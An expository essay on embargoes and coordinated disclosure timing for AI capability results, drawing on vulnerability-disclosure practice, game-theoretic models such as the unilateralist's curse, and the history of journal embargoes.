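# Embargoes and Coordinated Timing for Announcing AI Capabilities

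## What an embargo is and which AI results it could cover

An embargo is an agreement or order to keep information unpublished until a stated time or event. Medical journals use embargoes to give reporters time with a new study, and software companies use them to fix security flaws before attackers learn about the flaws. An AI company that finds its system can do something striking or dangerous can likewise announce it at once or wait. The company itself, a group of rivals, an outside body or a government could decide how long the wait should last.

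*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how attackers might use AI, asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay" publishing for security reasons. At the time, AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

### Terms

Science journalism and computer security have both long used embargoes, but they define the word differently. EurekAlert! (2018), a service that passes science news releases to reporters, defines an embargo as an exchange in which reporters see a study early and agree not to publish before a set date and time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws, uses a looser definition. Its *Embargo Principles* describe "an informal agreement" among the parties to a case to keep quiet about a flaw until a stated time. A government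 can also issue an order forbidding publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. A company's order to its own staff to say nothing until a launch date is an embargo too, though it binds only them.

The embargo holder is the person or body that sets the release time and can change it. Defection means publishing before that time. The term covers even outsiders who never accepted the embargo and may not know it exists, because the information becomes public either way. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) warns of a "defector problem", in which some organisations agree to withhold research while others carry on and gain a competitive edge. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a result that the first is withholding, can end an embargo without anyone acting in bad faith.

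An embargo could cover two kinds of AI result. A dangerous capability result is evidence that an AI system could help people cause serious harm. A headline capability result is an achievement whose announcement brings prestige, customers or investment, whether or not it is dangerous. One result can be both. For example, a system that breaks a widely used cipher would endanger the public and bring its maker prestige.

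"Dangerous" is harder to specify than the definition suggests. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, took its list of dangerous capabilities from a 2023 US executive order. The list covers capabilities that make it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that let a system evade human control. The researchers interviewed 66 experts, and many of them independently complained that definitions of this sort are too vague. A vague definition leaves the company to judge whether its own result counts as dangerous.

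The proposal also names three roles. The finder discovers the problem, the coordinator manages its disclosure, and defenders can reduce the harm. The proposal is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of reporting a software flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and whom to tell next, which the people involved keep asking until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. For an AI capability, the finder will often be the company that built the model. That company may also be a defender, since it can restrict the model, and it may have a product to sell. In ordinary software, these interests more often belong to different parties.

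### The fact, the method, the evidence and the model

Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the decision about releasing an AI result into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). The content of a capability result has at least four parts, each of which can have its own release date: the fact that the result exists, the method, the supporting evidence and the model itself.

Even the bare fact that a result exists, which looks like the safest part to publish, carries what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, because it can point attackers towards an idea they might have missed. It also tells a rival laboratory that the problem has a solution, which is very useful when deciding where to spend effort. But defenders can start work from the same announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) took this approach in December, when they announced weaknesses in some widely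 used cryptography but withheld the methods.

Skilled people can repeat the result using the method, and a usable model can let unskilled people repeat it too. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish the hazard of detailed information, which helps attackers with some technical ability, from that of ready-made software, which helps attackers with almost none.

Supporting evidence is difficult to handle under an embargo because it often contains the method. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in production. A commentary on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that outsiders would check the two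 results differently. For HAWK, anyone can run the finder's code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and watch it recover the keys. This is excellent evidence, but sharing the code discloses the attack. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts may still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim, and a proof about an algorithm will normally spell out the algorithm.

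Companies have options between silence and full publication. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades them, from bare assertions about internal tests to full reports with transcripts, and warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider independent evaluators who work inside a company. The public might hear nothing about such a review, hear only that it took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports, with a narrow right for the company to redact sensitive passages. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. Readers would then get an independent judgement of the evidence without seeing its hazardous parts.

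Someone can also try to prove knowledge of a result without disclosing it. In November 2026 Anthropic briefed cryptographers on an unpublished quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles on which some newer encryption rests. One of the people briefed, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can feasibly run backwards, so Hoskinson could later reveal the title and show that he had known it. As Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts, someone else used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. (A long random string, added to the title before hashing, would have defeated the guessing.)

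### Reasons to wait

The reason to embargo a dangerous result is to give defenders time. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, this can work only while attackers either don't know the capability is available or have no access to a system that has it. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software maker can write a patch, and companies that synthesise DNA can improve how they screen orders. If defenders can do nothing useful, waiting mostly postpones the harm.

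Ovadya and Whittlestone add an argument they call the access ratchet, which is that once people have easy access to a technology, nobody can generally take it away. Because a company can publish a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one, a short wait looks like the less harmful mistake when the company is unsure how dangerous the result is. The argument weakens as rediscovery becomes more likely, since the company then has less control over whether the result gets out. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give the sceptics' view that another group with enough motivation will probably build and release the technology anyway, and the reply that even a delay can make a substantial difference if somebody uses it to build defences.

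There can be reasons to embargo a headline result even when it endangers nobody. An embargo gives outside experts time to test the result before the press repeats it. EurekAlert! defends news embargoes on similar grounds, saying they give reporters an equal start and time to write accurate stories. An embargo also lets groups that reached the same result agree to publish together, so that they share the credit. Finally, it can avoid drawing attention away from other people, which was the issue when AI companies announced results around the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A company that waits for any of these reasons may lose the first headline to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to others.

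Delaying a release can also generate publicity. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya record one researcher's suggestion that the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. EurekAlert! similarly warns press officers that reporters may see "arbitrary" embargoes as artificial hype. The commercial stakes have since grown. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described its Astra model as reaching a "critical" cybersecurity threshold while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning about a model's power also advertises the model, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which purpose was intended.

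### What waiting costs

Users of a vulnerable product cannot act on flaws they do not know about, and CERT/CC holds that they deserve to hear about those flaws and how the vendor handles them. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* aims to balance that need against the vendor's need for time. Attackers can still find a flaw on their own, whatever the defenders have agreed.

People inside the embargo know about the result before others do, and they can move their own systems, money or research first. On a larger scale, Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI advances, and that a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. They think established procedures for deciding what to publish would reduce both problems.

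Errors also last longer when few people can look for them. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) says of GPT-2 that restricting publication can prevent malicious use, but can also prevent proper evaluation. Rumours add more errors. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, dates Anthropic's briefing on the lattice algorithm to 16 November and the algorithm's publication to 30 November. In the last days before publication, people online claimed that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects much of today's traffic. The real algorithm needed a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

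Recht, a fierce critic of the AI companies, concludes that Anthropic had no need to embargo the result, though he acknowledges that he is arguing from hindsight. Aaronson, whom Recht blames for setting off the rumours, also could not see why Anthropic kept the paper back once the rumours were circulating. By then the public knew that a secret existed but could not find out how little it threatened them.

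### Secrecy, staged release and pauses

An embargo is temporary. Under CERT/CC's rules, it must have an unambiguous end date and time, should last from a few days to a few months, and may not become an indefinite delay through repeated extensions. Some AI proposals are less strict. Ovadya and Whittlestone would let an embargo end with an event instead of on a set date, such as when someone else replicates the technology. They also list periodic evaluation, in which the finder reassesses the risk every two months, say, and then decides whether to release, so a finder who always decides to wait would keep the technology secret permanently.

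The end of a CERT/CC embargo permits publication but does not require it, so even a firm end date does not guarantee that a result will appear. Outsiders who have never heard of a result cannot tell whether its finder is waiting to publish it or has suppressed it. Medicine addresses this problem through prospective registration, in which researchers publicly record a study before it starts so that others can notice if the results never appear. A company could in principle register a dangerous-capability test in the same way.

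Staged release means giving access to a model or finding in steps, starting with chosen groups. OpenAI's plan for Astra, as Axios described it, was to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. The existence of those capabilities was therefore public from the start, even though access to them was restricted. A developer can stage a model's release while keeping the method behind it under embargo.

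A pause, unlike an embargo, stops the research itself. Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery down, because adversaries may make similar discoveries regardless. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company selling encryption products, makes this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. The same premise counts against long embargoes, because if others will find the result anyway, a delay gives defenders only the time until they do.

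### Who sets an embargo, what enforces it and what follows defection

These three questions apply to every arrangement, but the answers differ considerably in existing practice. EurekAlert! typically accepts only embargo times set by the source of the news, usually a journal or a conference. In a CERT/CC case, any participant may propose an embargo and any other may refuse it. AI companies have often made the decision alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, found that one developer aimed to inform governments about critical capabilities but kept discretion over what to tell them, and did not commit to sharing evaluation reports with the public.

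Enforcement can rely on contracts, law, access or reputation. CERT/CC distinguishes its embargoes from non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts and can carry penalties. Participants in its embargoes may leave at any time, and the sanction is that others may not want to work with them again. An embargo is more likely to fail if it includes more people or runs longer.

When someone breaks an embargo, the other parties have to decide how to handle both the information and the defector. CERT/CC says an early leak makes the embargo "effectively moot", and everyone should then go public at once with whatever advice they have. It recommends no punishment for leakers, though vendors remain free to choose their future partners. That leniency suits a dangerous result, where the urgent task is to protect people. It is less suitable for a headline result, because the defector gets the attention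 it wanted and a correction a week later does not restore that attention to the others.

### What the evidence can show

Formal models can show which assumptions make waiting worthwhile, but not how often those assumptions hold. Journals' records and interviews show how sanctions affect reporters who will also want access to later studies. Audits of trial registries can count how many studies known to have started are missing results, and patch data can show whether defenders used the time they were given, at least for flaws that have a patch. The outcomes are known in the histories of fission, cryptography and bird flu, but there are few such cases, and people tend to write about the dramatic ones. Laws and agreements set out duties, but people may not fulfill them. Evidence from other fields may not apply to AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sees no reason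 to assume that disclosure norms suited to another field will suit AI, and Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that a norm can exist in a field without people following it or benefiting from it. Evidence about AI embargoes themselves consists mainly of cases from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from the companies involved or their critics. Sometimes the most useful number is missing. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot work out how long they waited.

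## Formal models of waiting and announcing early

An embargo can fail even when everyone involved wants the best outcome for the public. One reason is the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people could each publish a dangerous result, and each will do so only if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Their judgements differ because each contains some error. One publication is enough to make the result public, so whether it comes out depends on the most optimistic estimate.

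If five laboratories hold the same result and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten laboratories, it is 65%. To keep this chance at 10% with five laboratories, each would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about 2%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive each agent's chance of publishing from the size of people's errors. Each agent's estimate equals the true value of publishing, V, plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, then one agent publishes a harmful result (where V is negative) with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a lone agent wrongly publishes 16% of the time, but the chance that someone publishes is about 50% with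 four agents and 58% with five.

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The result depends heavily on the errors being independent, but laboratories that run similar tests and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of publication would stay at 10% however many laboratories there were, so the real figure for five is probably between 10% and 41%.

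The curse also works in reverse. When a step needs everyone's consent, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides whether it is taken. An embargo therefore tends to last too long if any member can extend it, just as it tends to end too soon if any member can break it.

### Remedies, and the warnings they could suppress

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is to pool their evidence. This may lead them to agree, but sharing hazardous information can itself be the harm they are trying to avoid, and well-informed people often still disagree.

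An agent that cannot talk to the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by estimating the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one worked example, a lone agent should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

Experiments on a similar problem, the winner's curse in auctions, give little reason to expect people to make this correction unaided. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people bid for a company whose value only a simulated seller knew. The company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but the seller accepted only bids that at least matched its own valuation. An accepted bid was therefore a sign that the company might be worth little. In one version the best bid was 3.00, and a buyer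 who overlooked this sign would bid 3.56. Actual bids were higher still. In another version the same oversight leads buyers to bid too little, and actual bids were lower still. Eagerness alone therefore can't explain the errors. The bidders failed to consider what they could infer from winning, and a laboratory deciding whether to publish alone has to consider much the same thing. A laboratory may reason more carefully than a bidder in an experiment, but it would also have to guess how many rivals hold the result.

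In the last remedy, agents keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member decide, stops the group from leaning towards publishing, although the group has to live with that member's mistakes. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle estimate. Agents who cannot hold a vote can adopt the rule of publishing only if they think a majority would approve. Giving the decision to a single embargo holder is a version of this remedy.

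Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among only those able to publish would exclude a laboratory that thought the research too dangerous to begin, making a decision to publish more likely. Including a laboratory that will publish regardless of the vote lets it influence the group's decision without being bound by it.

The main objection to deference is that a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the US position in the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. An employee who believes that an AI company is hiding a dangerous capability is in a similar position. Bostrom and colleagues reply that outsiders could have a say, and that people may remember dissent that turned out well better than dissent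 that turned out badly. They also concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved history. An essay titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues think the concession matters less today, because earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight, whereas modern science rewards originality and being first.

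Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually correct for the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. Once someone has published working attack code, no later testing can catch the mistake. The case for deference is therefore strong for publishing methods but weaker for simply warning that a danger exists. A rule could require laboratories to defer on the method while leaving anyone free to warn defenders or a regulator.

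### Keeping one embargo for the sake of the next

The agents in the curse all mean well. A company that would profit from announcing early needs some other reason to wait, and the prospect of future dealings can provide one. Suppose several laboratories share results under embargo, and membership is worth c to each of them per period, perhaps because they get early warnings from one another. A member that announces first makes a one-off gain g, and the others exclude it from the next period onwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the member gives to the next period relative to the present one. Exclusion costs it cδ + cδ² + cδ³ and so on, which adds up to cδ/(1−δ). It therefore keeps the embargo when

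g ≤ cδ/(1−δ).

If a laboratory gains g = 10 by announcing early but loses c = 1 in every later period, its choice depends on its discount factor, δ. At δ = 0.9, the future losses are worth 9 today, which is less than the gain, so it announces early. At δ = 0.95, they are worth 19, so it waits. The decision changes at δ = g/(g+c), or about 0.91. Because a small difference in δ can reverse the decision, outsiders would find it hard to predict what a given laboratory will do.

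δ reflects more than patience, since future benefits count only if the arrangement survives to deliver them. Consider a company that discounts the future by 3% per period and sees a 5% chance each period that the arrangement will collapse. Its δ is about 0.92, and it waits. If the chance of collapse is 10%, δ falls to 0.87 and it defects. A known final period is worse. Members have nothing left to lose in that period, so they all defect, which removes the reason to wait in the period before, and so on back to the start. A company that expects one particular breakthrough to settle the competition for good is close to this situation.

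The formula also assumes that the others always identify the defector and never readmit it. They can easily see who made an early announcement, but an anonymous leak is harder to trace. If they identify the source only half the time, the expected loss at δ = 0.95 drops from 19 to 9.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so defection is again the better choice. Temporary exclusion also reduces the loss. At the same δ, exclusion has to last at least 15 periods to outweigh the gain, and rivals who want a leading laboratory's information may readmit it sooner.

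A race for priority raises g, the laboratory's gain from announcing at once. Let h be what it gains by announcing sooner when nobody else has the result. If a rival might announce first during the wait, with probability q, the laboratory also risks losing D, the difference between the rewards for coming first and second, so g = h + qD. If h = 2 and D = 20, then g is 4 when q is 10%, and even the less patient laboratory with δ = 0.9 waits. When q is 50%, g is 12, and that laboratory defects.

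Because q depends on what each laboratory expects of the other, two laboratories that trust each other may both wait, but the same two would both rush if each expected the other to. Rumours can change these expectations quickly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. An agreement to publish on the same day and share the credit would reduce D and so weaken the reason to rush.

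*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes devices that hold people to their commitments, either by changing their incentives ("soft" devices) or by removing options ("hard" devices). A penalty is a soft device, and in the example above, an immediate fine of 1 would be enough to keep the laboratory with δ = 0.9 from defecting. Hard devices are difficult to build for information, because a laboratory that has handed its paper to a third party can still announce what it knows. Laboratories can also make their commitments conditional, each promising to wait only while the others do.

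### Rediscovery

Even if every member keeps its promise, rediscovery can end the embargo. In the simplest model, rediscovery is equally likely on each day until it happens. If the average wait is M days, the chance of rediscovery within t days is 1 − e^(−t/M). When several groups search independently, their rates add up, so if five groups would each take a year on average, the first rediscovery comes after an average of 73 days. The table applies this model to defenders who need 90 days.

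| Average wait for one group | Groups searching | Chance of rediscovery within 90 days | Average days of protection, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 22% | 80 |
| 1 year | 5 | 71% | 52 |
| 90 days | 1 | 63% | 57 |
| 90 days | 5 | 99% | 18 |

Whether the third or fourth column matters more depends on the defence. The chance of rediscovery matters more when the defence is a single patch, which does nothing until it is finished. If defenders are fixing hundreds of separate flaws, each day of protection helps, so an embargo can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail before day 90.

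If others rediscover a result at a constant, known rate, sixty quiet days don't change the chance of rediscovery in the next thirty. If the rate is unknown, a quiet period is some evidence that rediscovery is slow, but the evidence is weak because an attacker who found the result would also keep quiet.

Rediscovery rates for AI results are unlikely to be constant. They will jump when a new model gives many groups the same ability, and they may rise when someone announces that a result exists. The groups are also not fully independent, since they build similar systems and apply them to similar problems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing new models. Researchers have measured rediscovery rates for some software flaws, but those rates may not apply to AI capabilities.

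### Setting the deadline

So far the time that defenders need has been fixed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) lets it depend on the deadline. In the model, a planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, gives a software vendor a protected period, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while its customers bear much of the harm from attacks, so the vendor tends to take too long unless the threat of disclosure speeds it up.

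The best deadline falls between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy. Suppose a vendor could finish a patch in 60 days under pressure but would take 150 days if left alone. Publishing the flaw on day 30 would leave customers exposed and unpatched for at least a month. If the vendor met a 90-day deadline instead, customers would be protected two months earlier than under secrecy.

Patch times are consistent with this. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effect on research into software flaws, looked at 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that sets vendors a 120-day deadline. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to use most of the time they get, although the figures cannot show how long they would have taken with no deadline.

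The model relies on the planner and the vendor being different parties. An AI company that finds a dangerous capability in its own system may fill both roles, in which case there is nobody to hurry it.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) adds users who may not install a patch. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers these users. Canann finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, because they would then have found a way to attack anyway. As AI makes the search easier, the danger to unpatched users becomes a weaker objection to disclosure.

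### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Arora and Canann both assume that a patch is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe drop that assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain when they learn something new from the publication, an effective fix exists, and they can spread that fix easily.

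Software flaws do well on this test because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Some other kinds of knowledge do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Designs for a uranium centrifuge help people build a bomb without helping anyone build better shelters against it.

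Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles these harder cases because it exploits social habits. Criminals once used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few would want to give it up. Detection software is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

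Their examples date from 2020 and mostly concern generated text and speech. Many of the dangerous results of 2026 concern software flaws, for which patches do work. But a patch removes only one flaw, and the method that found it can find others. A company could therefore have good reason to publish each flaw once the vendor has fixed it but withhold the method for longer.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory uses this excuse, all of them publish. They want researchers to ask instead which decision the whole field should make. Their framework still includes the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves, because attackers will not follow researchers' norms.

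### Models of AI companies

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how an AI company times the release of a powerful new model that can help both attackers and defenders in a contest over software flaws. The company decides when each side gets access. An attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each attempt at a step takes a week and has some chance of success, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

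At the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker is ready after about 7 weeks and a defender ships a patch after about 10. If only the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender finishes first. Withholding the new model from both sides does not help, because the defender then needs about 13 weeks and the attacker is still ready first. In the main version of the formal model, the company's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27.

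Landolt and colleagues conclude that early access for defenders is better than an "embargo", but they use that word to mean withholding the model from everyone, including defenders. Their result supports staged release, and it is not evidence against keeping quiet in public while defenders work with the model.

The length of the head start deserves little weight. It is 24 weeks when the two sides compete over two flaws but 12 weeks when there is only one. An AI model playing five kinds of security expert estimated the success rates, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data for the cost of delay. The direction of the result is more reliable, since a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs when they varied the success rates. They also say that attackers now turn patches into exploits within hours, whereas *SoK* finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably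 shortened. This disagreement matters little here, because the speed of reverse-engineering patches had the weakest effect of any ability in the model. Competition matters much more, because the defenders' head start ends when a rival releases a comparable model, but Landolt and colleagues leave competition for future work.

Ding models how competition affects a laboratory's decision to warn the public when it finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Defenders act on the warning, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when this happens, so it stays silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A leading company may therefore keep a dangerous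 result quiet even without an embargo, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Ding then adds the option of reporting to defenders confidentially. In the same example, the share of laboratories that report rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

Rewarding laboratories for public warnings can lower or raise the risk of an accident, depending on the size of the reward. With no outside reward, a laboratory warns only when it expects the defensive benefit to outweigh the added danger from a faster rival, so voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. In the example, a modest reward leads to more warnings and lowers the risk further, but a large one causes so much racing that public warnings raise the risk overall. Ding counts publicity as such a reward, so the danger is greatest when a dangerous capability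 result would also make headlines.

Ding chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real companies. The argument also requires that the rival can still catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it from trying. In the model, a warning reveals only the hazard, but a real announcement may include benchmark scores that show the rival directly how far ahead the laboratory is. The confidential reports help only if the rival never hears about them.

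## Journal embargoes: records, interviews and sanctions

Scientific journals have enforced embargoes for decades with little more than the threat of exclusion. A reporter who breaks one week's embargo may not get the next week's papers early, as in the repeated game described above. Cartwright's *Mind the hack* traces the practice to the 1920s, when newspapers' science editors began asking for advance copies of papers so they could understand difficult work before writing about it. By the 1950s, most elite journals were sending out advance copies under embargo.

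### From acceptance to release

When *Nature* accepts a paper, it sets a provisional publication date, which it usually confirms only four to seven days ahead. Under its publisher's rules (*Information for press and public information officers*), authors may discuss the paper with reporters only after this confirmation, and no more than a week before publication. At about the same time, the press office sends a summary of forthcoming papers to a registered list of journalists, who can read the full text on a password-protected site and contact the authors. The authors' universities can prepare their own press releases, but must hold them until the embargo ends, when the paper first appears online or in print. Authors can ask for a different date, but the journal decides, which makes it the embargo holder.

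Many other journals reach reporters through EurekAlert!, which belongs to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the publisher of *Science*. When Cartwright was writing, *Science* alone e-mailed about 5,400 journalists a week. Embargoes are also common among less famous journals. In 2014, Vincent Kiernan, a journalist who has long studied embargoes, surveyed the editors of 120 medical journals, and 67% of those who replied said they regularly offered reporters embargoed material.

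### The Ingelfinger rule

A reporter who breaks an embargo risks losing advance access, while an author risks having the paper rejected. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), adopted a policy of refusing papers whose findings had already appeared elsewhere, including in the press. Other journals copied this "Ingelfinger rule". By 1981 reporters and several medical editors were attacking it, and Ingelfinger's successor defended it in *The Ingelfinger Rule* (Relman, 1981). In 2000 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) told its authors not to hold press conferences or issue press releases, and to give interviews only under embargo. Knox (2000) reported that the journal wanted to reduce "Medicine by Headline", in which doctors adopt a new treatment before the full study is out.

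The rule binds authors for much longer than an embargo binds reporters. According to Physics Today, scientists must stay silent from the time they submit a paper, before the journal has decided whether to accept it.

An embargo can make a leak worse by preventing scientists from correcting errors. In June 2000 the website NASA Watch reported that NASA had briefed the White House on a possible discovery of water on Mars. Within two days the BBC and *USA Today* were running the story, about a week before *Science* planned to publish it. David Whitehouse, then at the BBC, wrote that brackish water appeared to be seeping from beneath the surface. The images showed only traces of springs that could have been two million years old. Whitehouse had not used the journal's press material, but the scientists who could have corrected him were not free to talk. NASA brought its press conference forward,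 and *Science* put the paper online early to clear up the confusion. In 2026 an embargo again held back accurate information after inaccurate rumours had spread, this time about Anthropic's lattice algorithm.

Preprints (papers posted online before peer review) have weakened the rule. *Nature* now says that neither a preprint nor a conference talk counts as prior publication. Authors may answer reporters' questions about a preprint, but the journal strongly discourages them from seeking coverage. Journals have also made exceptions for public health. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, NEJM, *Nature*, *Science* and others agreed that sharing data or preprints early would not count against a later paper.

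These exceptions help only if someone decides that the case is urgent. During a mumps outbreak in and around New York in 2009, health officials tried giving children a third dose of vaccine. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *When News Embargoes May Endanger Public Health* describes how David Schultz, a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, later wanted to say whether the extra dose had worked. Articles in two journals allowed him to report that officials had tried it, but the results were under embargo at a third, *Pediatrics*.

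### Effects on coverage

In *Embargoed Science*, Kiernan (2006) surveyed 25 US daily newspapers and interviewed reporters in depth. Kiernan concludes that embargoes encourage "pack journalism", in which reporters all cover the same papers from a few journals and have little reason to look elsewhere. In an essay adapted from the book for the American Physical Society, Kiernan rejects some reporters' complaint that journals hold them captive, pointing out that reporters asked for advance copies in the first place and benefit from a dependable supply of stories with a ready-made reason to run them on a particular day. Interviews are a good way to find out why reporters cooperate, but they cannot show what the same newspapers would have printed without embargoes.

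Lemke, Brede and colleagues (2021), in *Research articles promoted in embargo e-mails receive higher citations and altmetrics*, identified 715 papers from 2016 and 2017 that publishers had promoted in embargoed e-mails, using the archive of a German organisation that helps science reporters. They matched each paper with a randomly chosen one from the same journal and month. The promoted papers averaged 26.1 mentions in mainstream media, against 2.5 for the others. Three-quarters of the unpromoted papers received no mainstream coverage, compared with 8% of the promoted ones. Promoted papers also averaged more citations, 26.4 against 14.6.

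Publishers presumably promote the papers that reporters would have found interesting anyway, so the e-mails may not have caused the whole difference. Lemke and colleagues leave the question open. An older study that they review, by Phillips and colleagues, used a natural experiment. NEJM papers that the *New York Times* covered received more citations than similar papers, but those it wrote about during a strike, when it did not distribute the newspaper, had no such advantage. This suggests that publicity itself has some effect. Kiernan later took account of 24 newspapers and three television networks and found that coverage in the *Times* had no separate association with citations, so the publicity may have come from the press as a whole.

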